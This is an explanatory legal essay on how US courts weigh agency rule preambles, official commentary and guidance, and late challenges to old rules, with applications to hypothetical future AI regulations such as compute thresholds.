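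*AT&T Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2020) was a dispute over one missing word. In 2011 the FCC adopted rules to phase out the fees that telephone companies charge each other for connecting calls. The rules capped both "intrastate" and "interstate" rates for established local carriers, but the equivalent provision for their competitors mentioned only "intrastate" rates. Yet the FCC said in its Federal Register explanation that the rules capped all interstate rates. Aureon, an Iowa company in the competitors' category, raised its interstate rate in 2013 from $0.00623 to $0.00896 a minute. AT&T refused to pay Aureon's bills in full, and the FCC found that Aureon had broken the rule.

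The D.C. Circuit set that finding aside. The FCC had argued that its published explanation was part of the binding regulation. The judges answered that publication in the Federal Register does not make a document binding, since agencies must publish policy statements there too. They repeated a test that Antonin Scalia had set out as a D.C. Circuit judge in 1986, under which the status of the words depends on whether the agency designated them for the Code of Federal Regulations. Where the preamble and the Code disagree, the Code controls. The FCC also pointed to a note in the Code that referred readers to a chart in its explanation, and the chart mentioned interstate rates. The court thought this a strange way to add to a rule, and held that a one-page summary could not override specific text.

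The Supreme Court was more forgiving in *Gardebring v. Jenkins* (1988). According to Stack, the final version of a welfare rule omitted the word "recipient", which had been in the proposal. The justices treated the omission as an accident and read the word back in, relying on the agency's comments and the rule's history. An agency that leaves out a word today should not count on a court to restore it.

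These rulings limit how HHS can use its preamble to section 92.210, the rule on patient care decision support tools. HHS probably could not penalise a hospital merely for lacking a process to evaluate the tools it buys, because that factor appears only in the preamble. It would have to show that the hospital had failed to make the "reasonable efforts" the Code requires, and could cite the preamble only to help explain that phrase.

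The D.C. Circuit has left open the possibility that a preamble statement could bind people in some "unique cases". In an earlier case, it gave no legal effect to the EPA's preamble statements on "high wind events" because they were not in the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Preambles and state law

Agencies sometimes use a preamble to announce that their rule overrides, or pre-empts, state law. The Supreme Court considered such an announcement in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after the drug Phenergan, injected by a risky method, entered an artery. She sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, because the label warned of the danger but did not tell clinicians to use a safer intravenous drip. Wyeth replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, and cited a 2006 preamble in which the agency declared that lawsuits like hers interfered with its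 role.

The Supreme Court ruled for Levine. It assessed the preamble under *Skidmore* and gave it no deference, partly because the FDA had never invited comments on pre-emption. The FDA's view also conflicted with evidence of what Congress wanted. For years the agency had regarded state law as a complement to federal regulation, and it had changed its position without a reasoned explanation. The Court accepted that an agency regulation with the force of law can override conflicting state requirements, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* the FDA had only asserted pre-emption in a preamble.

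The Kansas Supreme Court followed that approach in *Powerback Rehabilitation, LLC v. Kansas Department of Labor* in September 2025. In November 2021, HHS had issued a rule telling most health care providers that receive Medicare or Medicaid money to require COVID-19 vaccination for their staff, with religious exemptions. HHS wrote in the preamble that the rule overrode state laws with broader exemptions. Kansas law required employers to accept an employee's signed statement of religious objection without asking whether it was sincere. Powerback questioned an applicant about her past vaccinations, decided that her objection was insincere and withdrew its job offer. The state labour department found a violation, but a trial court held that federal law prevailed, relying partly on the preamble.

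The state's highest court reversed by a vote of four to two, according to the law blog Religion Clause (*Kansas Supreme Court*, 2025). Citing *Peabody* and *AT&T*, the majority held that a preamble may persuade a court but is not enough to establish a conflict with state law. The binding text contained no words such as "supersede" or "preempt". The majority then compared the federal and state requirements itself. Federal law allowed an employer to question an applicant's sincerity but did not require it, so Powerback could have obeyed both laws by not asking. The dissenters thought Kansas had taken away a right that federal law gave employers.

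HHS withdrew the vaccination rule in 2023, two years before the court decided what legal effect its preamble could have. The ruling binds only Kansas courts, but it applied a Supreme Court precedent that courts elsewhere must also follow. If a federal agency said only in the preamble to an AI rule that the rule displaced state AI statutes, a company that stopped complying with those statutes would be taking a considerable risk.

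### Scientific claims in a preamble

Judges also use preambles as evidence of scientific fact, most often in claims for black lung disease. In December 2000 the Labor Department revised its rules on benefits for coal miners. In the preamble, it cited scientific studies and explained that coal-mine work can cause obstructive lung diseases, alone or in combination with smoking. Administrative law judges have since used that explanation to assess doctors who testify for mining companies.

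Blue Mountain Energy complained to the Tenth Circuit that a judge had given the preamble the force of law even though the public had no chance to comment on it. In 2015 the court held that a judge may use the preamble as one tool for assessing an expert but may not treat it as binding. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in 2023, after a judge repeatedly relied on the preamble to discredit a company's three experts. The appeals court concluded that the judge had simply found the preamble more persuasive, but it warned that decisions may lack sufficient evidence if judges rely on a preamble for things it does not contain.

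Judge Thapar of the same court had raised a stronger objection a year earlier. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *In Concurrence, Judge Thapar Cautions*, he thought that treating the preamble as binding would deprive the public of the notice and input that the law requires, and that this preamble undermined the regulations it introduced. *The Contra-APA Theory*, a law review note, replies that the preamble's medical findings have authority because Congress empowered the Labor Department to make them. On that view, evidence against the findings would have to be strong enough to invalidate the regulation itself.

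The reply has some force where Congress has told an agency to settle a scientific question, but it leaves little room for new evidence. It also shows how a persuasive preamble can become nearly binding, because a company gains little from the rule that a preamble is only persuasive if judges regularly reject any doctor who disagrees with the preamble.

An agency writing an AI rule in 2026 will probably make similar factual claims in its preamble, such as what a model trained with a given amount of computing can do. These claims are likely to go out of date faster than findings about lung disease. A judge in 2050 should find it easier to depart from an outdated claim in a preamble than from one in the Code, if courts still hold that preambles do not bind.

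### Competing theories, tested on one hospital

Judges reached these results without an agreed theory of how to interpret a regulation, and scholars have tried to supply one. The imagined 2040 hospital case tests their proposals well. The hospital argues that its AI system makes clinical decisions itself and so does not "support" them, while HHS relies on its preamble, which covers autonomous tools.

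Stack's theory is purposive, meaning that a court should read a regulation in light of its aims. This is hard to do with statutes, because Congress often enacts no statement of purpose and judges have to guess. But agencies must publish their reasons with every major rule, and courts already use those reasons to decide whether the rule is valid. Stack argues that courts should also use them to decide what the rule means, giving special status to the regulatory text and to the preamble, which contains the reasons. The text sets the outer limits, and within them the court looks for the reading that fits the agency's explanation.

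HHS would win under this approach. The definition covers "any automated or non-automated tool", which leaves room for an autonomous system, and the preamble resolves the remaining doubt. The approach would also prevent HHS from later adopting a reading that the text allows but the agency's original explanation rules out. Stack later argued that preambles deserve more weight than other guidance, partly because the White House reviews those written by executive agencies.

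In *Regulatory Textualism* (2015), the law professor Jennifer Nou reaches a similar result by different reasoning. Textualists look for the meaning that a law's words conveyed to the public, and many of them distrust legislative history. But according to Walker, in *Inside Regulatory Interpretation*, Nou wants judges to begin with the preamble's discussion of each provision. She considers it the best evidence of public meaning because it comes out of an exchange between the agency, the people who commented and the officials who supervise the agency. The HHS remarks on AI came out of such an exchange, so Nou's approach would also favour HHS in the hospital case. She would presumably give less weight than Stack to a passage about the department's general aims.

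Rozansky (2019), in *The Canons of Regulatory Textualism*, separates the regulatory text, which has legal effect, from the preamble, which is only legally significant. It then proposes four canons, or rules of thumb, for finding a regulation's public meaning:

| Canon | What a court should do | Effect on the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Text Rule | Read the regulation together with its published statement of basis and purpose | Helps HHS, which mentioned autonomous tools there |
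| Hard Look Canon | Prefer a reading that fits the reasons in the administrative record | Helps HHS, since exempting a tool because no doctor checks it would fit badly with a rule against discrimination |
| Logical Outgrowth Canon | Keep unclear words close to what the agency proposed | Probably helps HHS, which proposed to cover "clinical algorithms" and asked about AI |
| Delegation Canon | Avoid a reading that depends on an untenable view of the agency's statutory power | Little effect, unless a court doubts that section 1557 authorised the rule at all |

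The four canons are compatible here, but they could conflict in other cases. If an agency used its final preamble to announce an application that nobody could have expected from the proposal, the Whole Text Rule would support reading the rule that way and the Logical Outgrowth Canon would count against it.

A judge who followed the *Peabody* majority would start with the ordinary meaning of "support". If the judge decided that a system acting alone plainly does not support anyone's decision, the hospital would win. If the judge put more weight on the word "automated", HHS would win. The preamble would not matter in either case. Of these approaches, this one gives the hospital its best chance.

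Supporters of the text-only approach argue that the agency adopted only the codified words as law. They say a regulated person should be able to find every obligation in the Code, without searching hundreds of pages of the Federal Register for a qualification. In *AT&T*, the D.C. Circuit relied on a statute that sends agency documents with "general applicability and legal effect" to the Code. Defenders of preambles can point to the APA, which tells an agency to "incorporate in the rules adopted" a statement of their basis and purpose. Stack argues that this makes the statement part of the regulation. Walker finds the argument convincing and thinks textualists should accept it too.

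The lack of public comment on a preamble is a weaker objection than it seems, because agencies often change the regulatory text after comments close too. People who commented on the HHS proposal, for example, had not seen the term "patient care decision support tools", which became binding law in 2024. The objection is more convincing when an agency uses the preamble to reverse its position without inviting comment, as the FDA did in the Phenergan case.

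### What the people who write preambles expect

In 2013 Walker surveyed 128 federal officials who draft rules, at seven executive departments, the FCC and the Federal Reserve. Four of the 195 questions tested Stack's theory. About 97 people responded to each of the four, and the percentages leave out those who said they did not know.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Somewhat agree | Disagree | Did not know |
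|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies should write preambles partly to guide courts | 29% | 40% | 24% | 8% | 6 people |
| Agencies do write them partly for that reason | 22% | 39% | 27% | 12% | 11 people |
| Courts should use preambles to interpret rules | 31% | 47% | 21% | One person | 10 people |
| Courts do use them | 12% | 43% | 40% | 6% | 29 people |

Almost every drafter with an opinion thought courts should use preambles. But with the 29 "don't know" answers included in the total, fewer than four in ten agreed or strongly agreed that courts do. One respondent said that agencies "routinely blow this opportunity" to guide courts. Another thought preambles should explain the rule to the public.

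Walker thinks the answers support Stack, because they suggest that agencies write preambles with interpretation in mind. The evidence is useful but limited, since officials who have spent months on a preamble have an obvious reason to want judges to read it. At least one respondent also misunderstood the question, thinking it referred to the "purpose" section that some agencies put in the Code, and added that courts would probably make less use of a statement printed anywhere else. Half of the respondents who described their approach to interpretation called themselves textualists and about a quarter purposivists, so support for preambles was not limited to one school of interpretation.

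Stack's 2012 article had little visible influence on the courts in its first years. When Walker wrote, other works had cited it more than forty times, but no judicial opinion had.

### Must a rule stand on the reasons given for it?

A preamble matters most when someone challenges a rule's validity, because a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds that the agency itself relied on. This is called the Chenery principle, after *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* In 1943 the Supreme Court refused to uphold an SEC order because the SEC had based it on judge-made principles that did not justify it. The SEC then reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. By contrast, an ordinary act of Congress can survive a constitutional challenge if a judge can think of any reasonable basis for it.

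The *Chenery* principle made sense for statutory interpretation while *Chevron* was in force, because an agency interpreting an unclear statute was making a choice and could be asked to justify it. *Loper Bright* replaced that choice with a single best meaning, which judges find for themselves. The D.C. Circuit suggested in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (July 28, 2026) that the principle may therefore no longer apply to pure questions of statutory meaning.

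The case concerned a 2020 EPA rule on changes to large sources of air pollution. A plant owner needs a permit for a change that significantly increases emissions. Previously, the first step of the test for a significant increase counted only the emissions a project added. The 2020 rule let owners subtract the emissions it removed. If the limit is 40 tons, a project that adds 60 tons of a pollutant and removes 25 now stays under the limit at the first step, because the net increase is 35.

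Environmental groups argued that the EPA had defended this rule as a policy choice under an ambiguous statute. Because *Loper Bright* had abolished that kind of choice, they said, the court could not instead uphold the rule as the best reading of the Clean Air Act. If the argument had succeeded, it might have endangered other rules that agencies defended the same way before 2024.

The judges thought it "far from certain" that the Chenery principle applied, but they did not need to decide the question. The EPA had also written in the Federal Register that its approach was consistent with "the best reading of" the Act, and the court was satisfied that the agency would have adopted the rule on that ground alone. This alternative argument, in a preamble written four years before *Loper Bright*, helped the rule survive the change in doctrine.

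The EPA's explanation also helped it against the challengers' claim that it had promised a binding rule to stop companies from bundling unrelated changes into one project. The court found no such promise, because the EPA had openly described its test for related changes as non-binding. The judges added that the EPA might be acting arbitrarily if it ignored that test in future. A non-binding statement can therefore restrain the agency that made it.

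Other judges have expressed similar doubts about the Chenery principle. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary from a group critical of agency power, describes several of their decisions. In one, a trial judge asked whether an agency has anything left to do once a court has interpreted the statute. In another, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that where Congress has delegated no discretion, a court need not ask why an agency changed its reading of a statute, because the court itself decides what the statute means.

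If this view prevails, a court could uphold an old rule whose preamble relied on an abandoned legal theory, as long as it thought the rule matched the best reading of the statute. But the view covers only questions of what a statute means. In the same EPA case, the court still relied on the agency's published reasons when it upheld the decision not to require more record-keeping. An agency with delegated power to define "frontier model" would likewise have to justify its definition. If it set a threshold for training compute in 2026 without giving a reason, its lawyers could not supply one in 2050. The agency would have to adopt the threshold again and explain it properly.

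## What weight do official commentary and guidance carry?

An agency seldom revisits a rule's preamble after publishing it, but it keeps explaining the rule for as long as the rule is in force. Some agencies collect these later explanations in an official commentary, a set of notes kept alongside the rule and arranged section by section. Most rely on ordinary guidance. Courts have given official commentary more weight than other kinds of agency explanation, and in federal criminal sentencing the Supreme Court has treated it as binding since 1993. The Court is now reconsidering that position. A firm that relies on ordinary guidance may have little protection unless Congress has provided some.

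### Truth in Lending: a commentary with a shield

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to tell borrowers what credit will cost. Congress left the details to the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote them into a rule called Regulation Z. Borrowers could sue over small errors in a form, so lenders often asked the Board's staff for advice, and the staff replied in letters and in published interpretations.

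In *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Milhollin* (1980), car buyers in Oregon complained that the front page of their credit contracts did not mention the acceleration clause, which let the lender demand the whole debt at once if they defaulted. Neither the Truth in Lending Act nor Regulation Z settled whether it had to. The Federal Reserve Board's staff thought a lender need not disclose the clause separately unless it refunded unearned interest differently after acceleration than after voluntary early repayment. The Supreme Court accepted that view and held that staff opinions interpreting the Act or the regulation should decide such questions unless they were "demonstrably irrational".

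The Court reasoned that Congress had given the Board broad power over a technical subject. It also considered how much a form should disclose to be a policy choice, because too much detail can confuse borrowers. Finally, it thought Congress would prefer one administrative answer to a series of lawsuits with different results. The justices cited *Milhollin* in *Kisor* as their example of how staff memoranda published in the Federal Register could earn deference.

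Since 1974, the Act has also protected lenders from liability for anything they did in good faith and in conformity with the Board's rules or interpretations, even if the Board later withdrew the interpretation or a court found it invalid. In 1976 Congress extended this protection to interpretations by authorised staff. The Court in *Milhollin* took the protection as a sign that Congress wanted lenders and judges to treat the Board's interpretations as authoritative.

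In 1981 the staff replaced its accumulated letters with a single official commentary, which now appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as a supplement to Regulation Z. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over most of the Board's work on the Act in 2011, updates the commentary. The Bureau states at the start of it that good-faith compliance with the commentary protects a lender from liability. Anyone may ask for an official interpretation, and the Bureau normally adds its answer to the commentary instead of issuing it separately.

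Official commentary is of little use on a point it does not address clearly. In *Chase Bank USA v. McCoy* (2011), Chase raised James McCoy's credit card interest rate after a late payment and applied the increase from the start of the billing cycle, as the card agreement said it could. Regulation Z required notice of a change in the contract's terms, and McCoy argued that the increase was one. Chase replied that it had only applied the existing terms. The Supreme Court found the regulation ambiguous, and the commentary largely repeated the ambiguity. The Court therefore deferred to a brief in which the Federal Reserve Board supported Chase. By then the Board had amended the regulation to require 45 days' notice of such increases in future.

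Lenders' statutory protection for following the commentary has proved more durable than courts' deference to it. Under *Milhollin*, courts were to follow staff opinions on both the Act and the regulation. After *Loper Bright*, a court would interpret the Act independently unless Congress had delegated the choice, and it would defer to the Bureau's readings of Regulation Z only if they met the conditions in *Kisor*. Neither decision affected the lenders' protection, because it is part of the statute. A lender that follows the commentary in 2026 has a defence for what it did then, even if a court decides in 2035 that the commentary's interpretation of the regulation was wrong.

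### The Sentencing Guidelines after Kisor

The United States Sentencing Commission, an independent body within the judicial branch, publishes guidelines that set a range of months in prison based on the facts of the crime and the offender's record. The range was mandatory in most cases until 2005, when the Supreme Court made it advisory. Judges must still calculate it correctly before they choose a sentence.

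The Commission needs the votes of at least four of its seven voting members to adopt or amend a guideline. It must also invite public comment and give Congress 180 days to reject the change. Congress did not impose these steps on the commentary that the Commission has printed with the guidelines since 1987. According to the Federal Public Defender's *Brief for Petitioner* (2026), the Commission at first expected judges to use its notes much as they use legislative history, to learn what the drafters intended. But it also warned from the beginning that a judge who ignored a note might be reversed on appeal.

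The Supreme Court gave the notes much greater force in *Stinson v. United States* (1993). The guidelines prescribed longer sentences for certain repeat offenders convicted of a "crime of violence", and the Commission had later added a note saying that a felon's possession of a gun was not such a crime. The Court likened a note to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation, rejecting a comparison to a congressional committee's report. Under *Seminole Rock*, that made the note binding unless it was "plainly erroneous or inconsistent" with the guideline.

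In *Kisor* (2019), the Supreme Court disowned that formula but did not overrule *Stinson*. Appeals courts then split. The Third, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits began to apply *Kisor*'s conditions to sentencing commentary. The Second, Fourth, Fifth, Seventh and Tenth continued to follow *Stinson*, reasoning that only the Supreme Court could change its own rule, that the Commission is not an executive agency, or that the guidelines and commentary form one integrated manual. The Fifth Circuit went furthest, holding in *United States v. Vargas* (2023) that "the commentary controls even unambiguous guidelines".

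The difference can be large when a note contains a number. In *United States v. Riccardi* (2021), a postal worker stole 1,505 gift cards worth about $47,000 in all. The guideline raised the sentence according to the "loss", and a note valued each stolen card at no less than $500, which brought the total to $752,500. The Sixth Circuit applied *Kisor* and refused to defer to the note because it could not read a $500 minimum into the word "loss".

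### Beaird and the 17-round magazine

In October 2022 a police officer in Dallas saw Kendrick Beaird point a gun at someone outside an abandoned restaurant. The gun was a Glock pistol with an empty magazine that could hold 17 rounds. Beaird had earlier felony convictions and pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm unlawfully. The guideline for that crime sets a higher sentencing range if the gun can accept a "large capacity magazine", but doesn't define the phrase. A note in the guideline's commentary defines it as a magazine that can hold more than 15 rounds.

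The trial judge considered the note binding under Fifth Circuit law. This raised Beaird's sentencing range from 51–63 months to 63–78 months, and the judge imposed a sentence of 72 months. The Fifth Circuit affirmed. On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether *Stinson* still states the correct rule.

Both parties asked the justices to set aside the Fifth Circuit's judgment, and the Justice Department agreed that the rule as that court applied it could not stand under *Kisor*. Because that left nobody to defend the decision, on May 6 the Court appointed Anthony Dick, a partner at the law firm Jones Day, to do so, according to *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

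The Federal Public Defender, representing Beaird, wants courts to give commentary no deference, only as much weight as its reasoning justifies. The brief relies heavily on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Beaird's lawyers argue that a commentary note cannot resolve such ambiguity in favour of a longer sentence, and point out that the note in *Stinson* shortened one. They add that a 17-round magazine is not "large" by present standards, since Americans own about 448 million rifle magazines that hold 30 rounds or more.

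Although the government agrees with Beaird, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur* (2026) argues that *Stinson* always included the limits that *Kisor* spelled out. A note cannot override a clear guideline, but many guidelines are unclear, so the government still expects courts to defer often. The government also stresses that the Commission's own rules require four votes for commentary too. In 2006, the Commission published the magazine note for public comment and sent it to Congress together with the guideline.

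Dick (2026), in *Brief of Court-Appointed Amicus Curiae Anthony J. Dick*, defends *Stinson* on a different ground. *Kisor* rests on a presumption that Congress wants agencies to interpret their own rules, whereas Congress expressly authorised the Commission to issue "policy statements regarding application of the guidelines", which Dick takes to include commentary. Dick also thinks the usual worry about fair warning does not arise, because judges are free to depart from the recommended range.

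*Rutherford v. United States* (2026), which the Federal Public Defender cites, weakens the argument from express authority. The Court interpreted the phrase "extraordinary and compelling" for itself, although Congress had told the Commission to describe what should count. The case was about the words of a statute, so it does not settle how courts should treat a note on the Commission's own text. But it suggests that even an express grant of power may give an agency less control than Congress seemed to offer.

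At the hearing on October 13, 2026, the justices appeared sceptical about ending deference, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, and some asked whether thousands of prisoners would seek new sentences. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reported that Justice Gorsuch worried a ruling for deference would put a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions, but that his colleagues seemed less concerned. Questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the outcome. The Court had not decided the case as of December 2, 2026, according to its docket, *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025). It normally finishes its term's cases by early July.

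Some outside groups want a broader ruling. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks the Court in *Beaird v. United States* to stop deferring to any agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations. The Court could also adopt Dick's fallback position, under which a note binds if it went through the same procedure as the guideline.

| Possible ruling | Supported by | Effect on sentencing notes | Effect on commentary to an AI rule |
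|---|---|---|---|
| *Stinson* stands | Dick | They bind unless plainly wrong | Little at first, but Congress might give an AI commentary similar force by expressly authorising it |
| *Kisor* applies | Department of Justice; the Federal Public Defender as a second choice | They bind if the guideline is truly ambiguous and the other conditions are met | Confirms the present test |
| Notes bind if they had the full procedure | Dick, as a fallback | Nearly all still bind | Might encourage agencies to put notes through notice and comment with the rule |
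| No deference in sentencing | Federal Public Defender | They can only persuade | Little for civil rules, but a note that widened a crime would be vulnerable |
| No deference to any agency on its own rules | Cato Institute | They can only persuade | The commentary could only persuade, so the binding text would matter more |

Suppose an AI rule covers models trained with "a very large amount of computing" and the commentary sets the line at 10^26 operations. If the Court applies *Kisor*, the number would have a fair chance, because "very large" leaves room for a specific threshold. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Trumbull* (2024) is encouraging for the agency, because the majority applied *Kisor* and deferred to the same 15-round note in another Glock case. Judge Bea agreed with the result, but thought the guideline's wording clearly covered a 17-round magazine as people understood that wording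 when the Commission adopted it.

If the Court rejects deference altogether, a developer in 2050 could argue, as Beaird does about magazines, that "very large" must be judged against the models then in use. By that measure, 10^26 operations might be ordinary. The agency would have to persuade the judge that the phrase kept its 2026 meaning. Putting a numerical threshold in the binding text would avoid this dispute under every ruling in the table, unless someone successfully challenged the rule itself.

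### Ordinary guidance and the firms that rely on it

Most agencies have no official commentary and explain their rules in ordinary guidance, which the APA exempts from notice and comment. This guidance includes interpretive rules, which explain how the agency reads existing law, and policy statements, which describe how it plans to use its discretion.

In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the exemption from notice and comment is broad. The Labor Department had advised in a 2006 letter that mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay. In 2010 it withdrew the letter and announced the opposite, without inviting comment. The lenders' association relied on a D.C. Circuit doctrine that required notice and comment before an agency could significantly change a settled interpretation of its regulation. The justices unanimously rejected that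 doctrine and held that if an agency can issue an interpretation without notice and comment, it can replace one the same way.

An agency that takes a firm to court must prove a breach of the statute or regulation, not merely of the guidance. Judges may still give the guidance weight under *Skidmore* or *Kisor*, and they are more likely to do so for a formal interpretation approved by the head of the agency than for a web page written by staff.

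Courts will also consider how an agency uses a document, even if the agency labels it non-binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside an EPA guidance document on monitoring air pollution because the EPA should have used notice and comment. The document included a disclaimer that it was not binding, but EPA officials treated it as settled and expected state regulators to apply it. The ruling makes it risky for an agency to write guidance in mandatory language, even though firms often prefer definite instructions.

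Guidance can change quickly, so a firm needs to know whether following it will provide a defence later. The safest protection is a defence written into statute, like the one in the Truth in Lending Act. A 1947 act provides one for overtime claims. An employer is not liable if it relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the head of the Labor Department's wage division, even if the department later withdraws it. In *Mortgage Bankers*, the Supreme Court cited this provision as one answer to the lenders' complaint. A lender that had relied on the 2006 letter could use the provision against claims for the years before 2010, but from then on had to follow the new interpretation or contest it.

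Without a shield, firms have weaker protections. A firm can argue it had no fair warning. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of a rule on toxic chemicals but cancelled the company's fine, because General Electric could not have known of that reading beforehand. A firm can also challenge a change of position as arbitrary if the agency ignored how heavily people had relied on the old position.

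Relying on an official's informal assurance is especially risky. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a health-care provider claimed Medicare money after the insurer handling the payments told it orally that it could. The Supreme Court let the government recover the money, reasoning that people who deal with the government are expected to know the law.

For an AI developer that follows official guidance, the main gap in protection may be private lawsuits. If a safety agency announced in 2028 that a company need not report a model it has only fine-tuned (adjusted with further training), the agency would find it hard to penalise a company for following that advice. But if the statute lets injured people sue, they could argue that the agency misread the law, and a court that agreed might hold the company liable. A shield modelled on the Truth in Lending Act would also block those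 suits, for conduct that took place while the advice was in force. Deference cannot guarantee that protection, because a court must first accept the agency's reading.

### The case for commentary and the replies to it

Supporters of commentary value its speed. The Sentencing Commission can amend a note at any time, while a guideline has to go through public comment and a 180-day wait. The Federal Public Defender replies that the Commission can amend its guidelines every year and brings no enforcement cases, so it seldom needs an immediate answer. That argument is weaker for AI, where a regulator may have to decide within weeks whether a new training method counts towards a compute threshold, and a company will want the answer before it starts training.

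Commentary also has room for examples that would clutter a rule. The Truth in Lending commentary covers particular fees and types of loan, which helps someone filling in a form more than a general definition would. Beaird's lawyers answer that the Commission can state clearly in the guideline anything it can state clearly in a note. They are probably right about a short definition such as the 15-round limit, but less convincing about dozens of worked examples.

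The uniformity argument that the Court relied on in *Milhollin* depends on courts agreeing about how much weight commentary carries. A judge in Texas has to follow the magazine note, while a judge in Ohio must first decide whether the guideline is ambiguous. The Federal Public Defender argues that amendments keep the law uniform better, because the Commission regularly uses them to settle disagreements between appeals courts. An amendment binds every court, but it cannot settle a dispute that arose under the earlier text.

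Critics' main objection is that an agency can use commentary to change what people must do without asking the public. Dick calls this worry almost entirely academic for sentencing, because the Sentencing Commission has put virtually all its notes through public comment and congressional review. But the Commission's internal rules commit it only to "endeavor" to do so, and a later Commission could stop. The objection is stronger against agencies that have no such practice.

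A note can also change a rule's meaning while the text stays the same. Until 2023, the guideline on repeat drug offenders listed making, importing, distributing and similar acts. The Commission added attempts and conspiracies in a note, and many courts applied the longer sentences to those offenses too. Another note extended "dangerous weapon" to objects that resemble one, such as a finger wrapped in a towel. The Department of Justice and Dick reply that the Commission may use a note only to choose among meanings the text allows. That limit works only if judges interpret the text before they turn to the note, and under the Fifth Circuit's rule in *Vargas* they could follow the note even where the text was clear.

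ACUS and the Federal Public Defender disagree about explanations that an agency issues together with its rule. ACUS saw an advantage in them, while the Federal Public Defender argues that an agency that already knows the answer when it writes the rule has no excuse for leaving it out of the text. Both can be right, but an agency that wants a definition to bind should still put it in the rule. The Commission has begun to do this. In 2023 it moved the disputed definitions for repeat offenders, including attempts and conspiracies, from the notes into the guideline.

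## Can a rule be challenged decades after it was written?

Companies and states can challenge a federal rule in court decades after an agency issued it, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision made this easier. A court may void the rule if the agency lacked the power to make it or never gave proper reasons for it. Small-reactor developers and several states are now suing over a definition that the federal nuclear regulator adopted in 1956. A definition of "frontier model" written in the 2020s may one day face a similar challenge.

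### How an old rule reaches a court

Corner Post is a truck stop in North Dakota that opened in 2018. It pays a fee to the customer's bank on each debit card purchase. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Board capped these fees for large banks at about 21 cents a purchase, under a statute that required them to be reasonable and proportional to the bank's costs. Corner Post thought the cap was too high and joined a lawsuit against the Board in 2021. A general statute gives people six years to sue the federal government after "the right of action first accrues". The lower courts counted from the publication of the rule, so by their count the deadline passed in 2017, the year before Corner Post opened.

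The Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the six-year limit for challenging a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act starts when the rule injures the plaintiff. The decision came three days after *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference. Justice Barrett's majority opinion reasoned that the limit starts only when the plaintiff can sue, and that nobody can sue under the Act until the agency's action has injured them. A new business can therefore challenge a rule of any age within six years of being injured by it. Justice Jackson predicted a "tsunami of lawsuits" in her dissent. The majority replied that the wording of the statute settled the matter, and that firms could already challenge an old rule when an agency enforced it against them.

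A party can also challenge an agency's position during another lawsuit. *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) began when a chiropractic practice sued a medical supplier over unsolicited faxed advertisements, which a 1991 statute prohibits. During the case, the FCC decided that the statute did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge felt bound by that decision and rejected the claims of everyone who had received the advertisements that way. The Supreme Court reversed by six to three, holding that a trial judge must decide independently whether the agency has read the statute correctly, unless Congress has ruled this out. Firms that benefit from an agency's reading are therefore at risk, because the people suing them can challenge it, as the chiropractic practice did.

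Anyone may petition an agency to repeal a rule. The agency has to respond, and the petitioner can sue over a refusal. Courts review refusals very deferentially and seldom order an agency to start a new rulemaking. But the D.C. Circuit has let petitioners challenge a refusal by arguing that the old rule exceeds the agency's statutory power.

| Route | Who can use it | Time limit | Result of winning |
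|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit under the APA | Anyone the rule injures | Normally six years from the injury | The court can void the rule for everyone |
| Argument in an enforcement or private case | A party to that case | None, unless Congress has barred the argument | The court disregards the agency's position in that case |
| Petition to repeal | Anyone | None for the petition itself, but a suit over a refusal has a deadline | The agency must usually think again |

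### What stands in a challenger's way

Congress has set much shorter deadlines for some agencies. Under the Hobbs Act, which covers many decisions of the FCC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), challengers must go straight to a court of appeals within 60 days of the agency's order. The deadline is the same for anyone the order injures later, so a company founded years afterwards cannot use this route. The Act also limits who may sue. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by Texas and a land company to a licence for storing nuclear waste, because neither had been a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding (Axios, *Supreme Court nixes Texas' challenge of nuclear waste license*, 2025).

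The Clean Air Act has a 60-day limit too, and it expressly bars companies from raising the same objection later in an enforcement case. That bar matters because, after *McLaughlin*, a short deadline alone doesn't stop a defendant from arguing decades later that the agency misread the statute.

Earlier judgments also protect old rules. *Loper Bright* left past rulings for agencies in place, and these are hard to overturn because the Supreme Court said that reliance on *Chevron* was not by itself a good enough reason to overrule one. But a precedent binds only the courts beneath the one that set it. The D.C. Circuit's 2014 decision upholding the debit card rule, which relied on *Chevron*, did not bind the trial court in North Dakota. That court held the rule unlawful in August 2025 but left it in force to allow for an appeal. It is also unclear how far a ruling that an agency's reading was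 "permissible" prevents the agency from choosing a different one later.

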